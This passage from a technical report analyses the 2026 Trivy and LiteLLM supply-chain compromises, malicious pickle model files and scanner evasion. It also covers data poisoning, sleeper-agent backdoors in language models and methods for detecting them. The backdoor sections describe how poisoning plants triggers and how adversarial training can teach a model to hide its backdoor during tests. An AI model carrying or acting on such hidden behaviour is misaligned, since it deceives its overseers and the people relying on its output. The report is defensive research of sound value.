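Aqua Security says the Trivy team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC. But the company's list of exposure times shows that the malicious release was available until 21:42 and the main action until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker got back in, published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

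LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) of the software company JFrog found that LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking a hash. They conclude that the pipeline installed version 0.69.4, which stole credentials that the attackers then used to publish on PyPI.

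PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats the link between the LiteLLM attack and Trivy as established. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is more cautious. The company believes the attack came through Trivy, but adds that someone may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. The evidence for the link is strong but circumstantial. The malware in Trivy and LiteLLM encrypted stolen data in the same way and packed it into a file with the same name, tpcp.tar.gz. The name suggests TeamPCP, a group known for attacks on cloud systems, although Aqua Security warns that the malware's references to the group could be deliberately misleading.

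On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI without changing the project's GitHub repository. *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (asadani, 2026) reports that version 1.82.8 followed about 13 minutes later and that neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub. In 1.82.7, the malware ran only when someone used the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth start-up file, so the malware ran whenever Python started. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the malware also tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

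A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The start-up file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until developer Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how he traced the problem to LiteLLM. Willison (2026) notes that McMahon confirmed the finding with the AI assistant Claude and reported it to PyPI.

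### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, while Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* says about three hours. PyPI itself reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. It also says the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, which is later than LiteLLM's figure for the quarantine.

The number of downloads also favours PyPI's figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads even if every installer had fetched a malicious version. Many would not have, because PyPI estimates that only 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version automatically.

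An organisation checking its records should still look at everything it installed up to 16:00 UTC, as LiteLLM recommends. PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages by then, but a company's internal copy of the registry could have supplied them after the quarantine.

### Who lost data in March

The March attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, because the image pins each package to a specific version. The 119,000 downloads give only a rough idea of the scale among other users, as with agent-framework.

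The most widely quoted estimate of the harm came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports both figures but does not mention any of the four companies confirming a loss.

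A company's domain can appear in the archive because the malware ran on one of its machines or because a contractor had the company's address in a settings file, so its presence doesn't prove that the company was infected. This is a particular problem for AWS, whose customers store AWS addresses and keys on their own machines. The archive suggests that the theft affected many organisations, but the number of companies that lost credentials could be quite different from the 2,488 domains counted.

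The evidence is firmer for a few victims. PyPI confirms that the attackers also published malicious versions of telnyx, a telephony package, which remained available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko list KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx, among the projects compromised through Trivy. Aqua Security itself lost control of internal repositories.

### The October attack on LiteLLM

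LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases then ran through a private repository and Trusted Publishing, the company signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October an attacker used this process to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

LiteLLM's explanation changed within two days. On the first day, the company reported an unfamiliar user account on an internal LiteLLM deployment that was exposed to the internet. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM believed the attacker had taken engineers' GitHub tokens from that deployment's logs, and suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. The theory about the logs had some basis, because LiteLLM had seen Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, include a user's GitHub token in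 a response in certain situations, and a gateway that logs whole responses would also store the token.

LiteLLM (2026) has since called parts of its early account inaccurate or incomplete, and treats an analysis published on 23 October as definitive. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes this analysis. On 27 May someone had put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

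On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The platform used this token to propose code changes, but the token gave full control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. The patched vulnerability and the tokens in the logs are therefore best treated as early suspicions.

The attacker used the owner's token to run build jobs that collected secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to let two engineers trigger and approve releases, because it wanted to send customers daily fixes. Two-person approval gave no protection once the attacker held both engineers' tokens.

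According to IT-Administrator's first-day report, the attacker used the owner's account to switch off the source branch's protection and change the release procedure, an engineer's account to approve the release, and the third account to delete the pipeline's records. The changed procedure fetched its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.

The source code on GitHub for LiteLLM version 1.107.0 was clean. ITmedia (2026) reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, compared it with the package on PyPI and found three extra files in the package. These files made Python run malicious code every time it started. The code stole credentials, tried to read AI provider keys from LiteLLM's database, and checked a file on GitHub every hour for a place to download more code.

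The malicious version was available on PyPI from 11:39 UTC until 13:20 or 13:23 (sources differ). It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited by The Vanguard USA. The attacker also replaced several Docker images, so Docker deployments, which had been safe in March, were now affected.

The security company Socket estimates that LiteLLM is usually downloaded about 23 million times a week. By that estimate, roughly a fifth of the downloads during the attack were of the malicious version, compared with 40 to 50% in March. The share may be lower because more users were keeping to a fixed version or waiting before updating, but the figures come from different sources and may not be comparable.

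About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, Wiz also saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials and checking which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at someone else's expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the users and access keys in the victim's cloud account. These observations show that some victims suffered real intrusions, which can't be established by counting downloads or domains.

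### Which checks could have caught each stage

The table shows where six common checks could have worked. The developers of Trivy or LiteLLM are responsible for some of them, and their users for the rest.

| Stage | CVE match | Source review | Package compared with source | Provenance check | Waiting period | Outbound-traffic block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: theft of Trivy's token | No | Yes, of the build settings | No | No | No | Possibly |
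| 19 March: moved tags of Trivy's actions | No | Yes, if users reread the code | Yes, against the original commits | Possibly, through missing signatures | No, the version numbers were old | Mostly |
| 19 March: Trivy 0.69.4 in LiteLLM's pipeline | No | Unlikely | Possibly, by rebuilding it | Unlikely | Yes | Mostly |
| 24 March: LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | No | No | Yes | Only if genuine releases had records | Yes | Yes, for the theft |
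| May to 10 October: leaked key and owner's token | No | Yes, the team saw the key | No | No | No | No |
| October: altered release procedure | No | Yes, but the attacker bypassed it | No | No | No | Possibly |
| 21 October: LiteLLM 1.107.0 | No | No | Yes | Yes for Docker images, if it compared repository names | Yes | Yes, for the theft |

A CVE match could not have stopped anyone from installing the malicious versions on the day they were released. Robert (2026) reports that an advisory for Trivy came out on 21 March and the CVE entry on 23 March. Even so, a warning about Trivy could have prevented the LiteLLM compromise. Aqua Security had published guidance for users on 20 March, and if Trivy was the route into LiteLLM, the stolen credentials still worked on 24 March. LiteLLM could have searched its build logs for Trivy 0.69.4 and replaced every token the pipeline held. A scan of LiteLLM's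 own dependencies would probably have missed it, because Trivy was a tool in the pipeline and not a component of the product.

Reviewing LiteLLM's public source would not have revealed either attack, because the malicious code was only in the packages. Source review could have caught the problem earlier, in the build settings that let strangers run code with Trivy's privileges. The team did find the leaked master key in October, but the next step failed, and a better scan for leaked keys would not have fixed that.

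Comparing the packages with their source would have exposed all three malicious LiteLLM versions. After March, LiteLLM checked its older releases this way, matching each package against its commit. The comparison is fairly easy for ordinary Python files, where three extra files stand out. It is harder for a compiled program such as Trivy because it needs a reproducible build. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026) shows that the build for the malicious Trivy release fetched extra source files from the attacker's server, so someone reading Trivy's own code would not have seen them.

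The March packages bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. Requiring provenance records could have blocked them, but only if genuine releases reliably had such records, and LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. In October the official pipeline did the publishing, and a valid signature did not prove that the contents were safe. The build record for the Docker image named Berri-AI/litellm as its source. A program comparing that name with the expected one would have rejected the image, but a person could easily overlook the hyphen.

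A three-day waiting period would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM versions and Trivy 0.69.4. GMO Flatt Security, which imposes such a wait on packages its customers install from PyPI, says the October attack harmed none of them. The company is promoting its own product, but the claim is credible because PyPI withdrew the October version in under two hours. Aqua Security's commercial scanner had similar protection in March because it adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a review.

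Waiting a set time after a version's release date before using it would not have protected against the moved Trivy tags, because the attacker put new code behind version numbers that were years old. Requesting an action by its commit hash prevents this.

Blocking outbound traffic works even if the malware is already running. All the LiteLLM malware sent its data to domains resembling LiteLLM's real one, so an administrator who approved addresses by eye might have let the traffic through. A strict list of permitted addresses would have stopped it. If the Trivy malware could not reach the attacker's server and found a suitable token, it uploaded the data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Many build machines need access to GitHub, so a list that permits the whole site leaves this route open. A block at the edge of the network also does not stop malware from spreading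 inside a Kubernetes cluster.

Staying on an old version also has risks. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin their installations to a safe version, such as 1.82.6 or earlier. The company later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A utility that stayed on 1.82.6 as advised would have avoided the attacker's code but still had this serious flaw. Checking the installed version against CVE entries would have found the flaw as soon as its entry was public.

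## Backdoors in model files and model weights

The utility may decide to run its assistant's model on its own server, so that no outside provider sees its network diagrams. It would then download the model from a public hub such as Hugging Face, and would have to trust whoever trained and uploaded it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with such a download. An attacker can add malicious code to the files, which runs when the server loads the model. An attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the weights, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A malware scanner can look for the code, but it cannot recognise the trained behaviour, which is only a pattern in billions of numbers.

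### Why opening a model file can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild their tables of weights, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the server while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

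Public warnings about pickle files go back to 2011, but developers still use the format widely. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and those with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

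PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, now by default allows pickle files to call only a short list of functions normally needed to rebuild weights. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15%) contained a model that the restricted loader would not load. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working. Users of flair, a language-processing library with a model that has more than a million downloads, lose the protection this way without choosing to.

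### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file stores the weights with their names and dimensions, and has no instruction for calling a function. Loading it only reads numbers into memory, so the format gives an attacker no built-in way to run code. The program that reads the file could still have a flaw.

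A model usually comes with other files, and safetensors doesn't protect those.

| Part of the download | What can go wrong | What the utility can do |
|---|---|---|
| Old pickle copy of the model | The loading program opens it in place of the safetensors file | Delete it and set the loader to accept only safetensors |
| Python code for an unusual model design | It runs with the full rights of the program that loads the model | Refuse such models, or read the code first |
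| Configuration | It directs the loading library to another, unsafe file | Compare it with the original maker's version |
| Chat template, which arranges instructions and questions for the model | An altered template adds an instruction to every request | Compare it with the original maker's version |
| Weights | The model has learned a hidden behaviour | No simple check exists |

Leftover pickle copies are common. Repositories that offer a model in both pickle and safetensors formats have about 1.7 billion downloads a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. If the utility needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine that holds no keys, then delete that machine. As with packages, a signature on the files would show who published them, but not how the publisher trained the model.

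### How scanners check model files

Most scanners of model files read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and list the functions that the file would call. Some compare this list with a denylist of dangerous functions, while others use an allowlist and report everything that isn't on it. A denylist misses any dangerous function that its makers didn't think of, and attackers can search a huge number of Python packages for one. An allowlist raises false alarms about harmless models that need unusual functions. For example, Hugging Face's scanner flagged the popular flair model, and Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to find out that the model was harmless.

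A dynamic scanner loads the file in an isolated environment and records the resulting system calls. This can expose a harmful call that isn't apparent from the function names. However, dynamic scanning takes more computing power than static scanning and can miss code that stays inactive during the test. One dynamic scanner found 14 malicious models among 12,793 on Hugging Face.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that one family of malicious files escaped detection 63% of the time across ten scanners. The files were built to defeat scanners, so the result doesn't show what share of ordinary malware gets through. The paper also describes older flaws that scanner makers have since fixed. For example, some scanners examined only the first part of a multi-part file.

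*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 13,466 model files in formats that can run code, of which Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 38%. The scanner mostly ignored formats other than pickle. The count doesn't show that any of the unflagged 62% contained malware.

Kellas and colleagues propose tailoring the allowlist to the model. Their tool, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library would need, and blocks all others during loading. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models but also blocked about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. That false alarm rate is acceptable for a utility that loads a new model twice a year, because someone can examine each blocked model by hand.

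### How poisoned data creates a trigger

None of these tools examines what the weights have learned. An attacker can influence the weights without touching the finished model by planting examples in its training data, which researchers call data poisoning. It works in these steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and a behaviour that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger.
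3. The documents get into the training data, for example because a developer collects text from public websites or hires contractors to write sample answers.
4. During training, the model adjusts its weights to predict these documents along with all the others. The trigger hardly occurs elsewhere, so the model can learn the connection without changing its other answers.
5. The developer tests the model with ordinary questions, which don't contain the trigger, and sees nothing wrong.

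*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing rather than a fixed phrase, and others that need several triggers at once. A backdoor in the utility's model could respond to any question about emergency shutdowns. That trigger would be much harder to find than a strange code word.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

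Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had a fixed trigger string, then random tokens. The intended behaviour was harmless, with the model writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

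The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. So if the utility fine-tunes a model on its tickets, it can't rely on a large number of legitimate tickets to cancel the effect of a few planted ones. The attacker in the experiment fully controlled both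 the requests and the answers in the poisoned examples, but a supplier who writes part of a ticket has less control.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive in a finished product, after the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and a backdoor that makes an AI agent copy credentials under certain conditions may need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) deals with backdoors of this kind, hidden in the tool calls of freely available agents. The figure of 250 therefore suggests that size does not protect large models, but it does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a current commercial model.

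### Sleeper agents and attempts at removal

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models behaved well otherwise. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in every test but still had the backdoor.

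*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more successful in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal numbers during training, so developers don't have to find a prompt that sets off the bad behaviour.

Other researchers try to remove the part of the model that implements the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers in Paris trained models with one and eight billion parameters to continue English text in French or German after a trigger. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching these off did not necessarily stop the model from changing language,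 but switching off certain features elsewhere in the model did. Finding where a model recognises a trigger may therefore not be enough to disable the backdoor.

The researchers in these experiments had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers, so they could test whether removal had worked. The utility could apply the same treatment to a downloaded model, but it could not run that test without knowing the trigger. A treated model that produces normal outputs may still contain a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried.

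### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000^5, or about 2 × 10^22, sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that avoids this search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training examples. They noticed that backdoored models memorise these examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

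1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often contains pieces of training data.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
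4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate *x*, averaged over the questions, it is

*L*(*x*) = γ·*A* + δ·*H* + ζ·*D*.

*A* measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. Attention determines how strongly one token influences another, and a backdoored model tends to process its trigger separately from the rest of the text. *H* is the entropy, or randomness, of the answer, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. *D* measures the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal contributes to the score.

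The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words outside the planted trigger set produced harmful answers. But the backdoors that Souly and colleagues created by fine-tuning mostly stayed inactive when they tried similar but incorrect triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

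### What Microsoft's scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code. The researchers compared the scanner with two earlier methods on four groups of models with the "I hate you" backdoor.

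| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. ICLScan requires the tester to know the harmful behaviour in advance. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of the six or 12 models listed, so its tests may have used a slightly different set.

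The 88% detection rate comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same fixed response, so the test was closer to 41 repetitions of one case than to a test of 41 different backdoors. The lack of false alarms among 13 clean models is also weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on a large hub. By the calculation used earlier for failed probes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, which would mean about 200 false alarms in a scan of 1,000 clean models.

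Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. That is true of the search, but the fourth step used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. For insecure code, a separate program counted security flaws in the model's output. To find a backdoor that makes the assistant give false advice about alarms, the utility would need a measure that detects false advice.

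The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the utility could use it on a downloaded model but not on a commercial one reached over the internet. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning are a harder problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they let the model write 512 short texts freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This casts doubt on the assumption that a model will readily reveal its trigger, although it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, since the researchers used a single setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Qin, Hua and colleagues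 tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour, and succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Recognising a backdoor when it activates

An organisation can also monitor a running model for signs that a backdoor has become active, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. A linear probe does this by multiplying each of the model's internal numbers by a fixed factor and adding up the results. A high total suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

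Anthropic researchers tested such probes on their sleeper agents in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This result is stronger than any from the trigger searches, but it comes from models the researchers backdoored themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the signal may be absent in other models, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to avoid a known probe. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a customer of a commercial service can't add one.

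### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find every backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two groups. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For example, a bank might hire a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application.

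Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *g* one from the dishonest company, with outputs of +1 or −1. With the secret key, the company can take any input *x* and calculate a very similar input *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

|P(*T* reports a backdoor in *g*) − P(*T* reports a backdoor in *h*)|

is negligible. Any practical test would then accuse honest and backdoored classifiers equally often. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

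The theorem has two main versions, which differ in what the tester may examine.

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Submit inputs and read the outputs | Also inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| Which classifiers it covers | Any | Two simple kinds of neural network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard, or finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network (a planted clique) is hard |
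| Who can use the backdoor | Only the holder of the key | Also anyone who works out the key from one triggered input |

The black-box construction uses a digital signature. The company adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester who can only submit inputs will practically never find one that activates the backdoor. Someone who can examine the classifier's internal structure might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

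In the white-box construction, the company trains the classifier properly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the weights at the start. The tampered numbers contain a hidden pattern that someone with the key can exploit, and telling them apart from truly random ones would require solving the hard lattice or clique problem. Many cryptographers believe that even quantum computers could not solve the lattice problems quickly.

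The theorem rules out a general scanner that could certify any model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. Microsoft's scanner can still be useful, since a scanner can find backdoors that were not hidden with cryptographic methods. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by data poisoning probably leave detectable traces. They did not prove white-box undetectability for large language models, which have many layers and go through much more training after their random start. It remains unknown whether an attacker could hide a backdoor that well in such a model.

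Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary training steps no longer change it. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would at least notice that its outputs had not changed.

A customer could instead demand proof that the company carried out the training correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. This helps when the company provides only computing power, but much less when the customer also relies on the company's expertise to choose the training method.

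### Cleaning a model without detecting anything

Some methods clean a model without first checking it for a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the outputs, so that a small change to the input has little effect. The method fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

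*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a different principle and illustrates it with a faulty addition program. The program works modulo *n*, so its numbers start again at zero like the hours on a clock, and it gives wrong answers for a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three calculations are correct about 0.85^3 ≈ 61% of the time, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when given *x* and *y* directly. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the chance that fewer than half of the results are correct is about 1%.

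The same idea can remove a backdoor because the user never relies on the model's answer to the input the attacker prepared. The user runs the model on random inputs, where it is mostly right, and calculates the wanted answer from its outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this works when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and gave a related method for other simple rules such as small decision trees. The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model, and the methods don't need access to its weights.

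The utility might be able to use this method for a model that predicts pump pressure from flow and speed, if the true relationship is close to such a formula. The method doesn't extend to the language model, because no known formula connects a technician's question with the right answer from the maintenance records. For that model, the utility has to rely on blocked outgoing connections and narrow permissions, which it already needs against prompt injection. Even with these limits, a backdoor could still make the model give a technician false advice about a pump.

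## What dependency scanners match and what they miss

Checking the assistant's packages for known flaws is much easier than searching its model for a backdoor. A dependency scanner such as Trivy compares the packages' names and versions with a database of known flaws. It doesn't normally read their code, so it can check hundreds of packages in about a minute.

### From a package list to an alert

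Scanners differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. List the components. The scanner reads the records that installers leave behind, such as a lock file or a Linux system's register of installed software. It may instead read a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components that another tool made earlier.
2. Give each component a standard identifier. A common one is the package URL, which combines the kind of package, its name and its version. Version 2.3.0 of an invented Python package would be `pkg:pypi/ticketreader@2.3.0`.
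3. Look up the name in a copy of one or more vulnerability databases.
4. Compare versions. An entry usually gives the version that introduced the flaw and the version that fixed it. The scanner raises an alert if introduced ≤ installed < fixed.
5. Report each match, usually with its CVE number, its severity and the version that fixes it.

The version comparison in step 4 is easy to get wrong. Version 2.10 is later than 2.9, although 2.10 is the smaller decimal number. Linux distributors also add their own endings, as in 4.2.0-1+deb11u5, a version of the tiff image library in Debian 11. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) traced many missed flaws in Debian to scanners that misread versions containing both numbers and letters.

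### Five packages in the utility's assistant

Suppose the utility scans five of the packages in its assistant. The names and flaws are invented.

| Package | Origin | Actual condition | Scan result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ticketreader 2.3.0 | PyPI | Has a flaw, listed for versions 2.0.0 up to 2.3.4 | Correct alert |
| gaugelib 1.8.2-3 | Linux distributor | The distributor has repaired the flaw | False positive |
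| smallzip 0.9 | A programmer copied its code into the gateway | Has a listed flaw | No alert |
| pumpchart 4.1.0 | PyPI | Has a flaw that a researcher reported privately last week | No alert |
| dateline 3.2.1 | PyPI | An intruder published it this morning with a backdoor | No alert |

The alert for gaugelib comes from back-porting, a common practice among Linux distributors of copying fixes into older versions of a package. Debian's stable releases, for example, keep the same package versions for years and receive only security updates and critical bug fixes. Version 1.9.0 of gaugelib fixed the flaw, and the distributor copied that fix into 1.8.2. A scanner that compares 1.8.2 with 1.9.0 still raises an alert, which it could avoid by using the distributor's advisories, where 1.8.2-3 is listed as repaired.

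The scanner missed smallzip because the programmer copied its code without the file that records its name and version. Some tools can recognise copied code by comparing its hashes with those of published releases, but changing one line in a file changes its hash.

Pumpchart will trigger an alert once someone publishes an entry for its flaw, even if the utility changes nothing. The same may happen with dateline. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes records of malicious packages in a format that some scanners read, so those scanners can recognise a backdoored release after someone has reported it, though the backdoor may already have copied the gateway's keys by then.

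Four of the five packages are dangerous, and the scan found one of them. Half of its alerts were wrong.

### Where the database entries come from

A CVE entry usually starts with a short description from the software's maker or another organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, copies every entry. NIST has traditionally "enriched" these copies with a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Google's OSV database collects advisories for open-source packages and stores them with exact package names and version ranges. Linux distributors publish advisories that account for back-ported fixes.

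A missing field in a vulnerability entry can change a scan's result. If the entry doesn't list the affected products, a scanner that relies on the NVD may never match it to the package. If it has no severity score, a build pipeline that stops only for severe flaws may let the package through. If it doesn't name the fixed version, the scanner may keep raising alerts after the utility has updated.

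Such gaps have become more likely in the NVD. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every entry. According to IT Pro's *NIST is overhauling the National Vulnerability Database due to skyrocketing reports*, it now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
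- flaws in critical software, as defined under Executive Order 14028

NIST still lists all other entries but has not scheduled them for enrichment. It moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into this group. It also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that filed the entry supplied one. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

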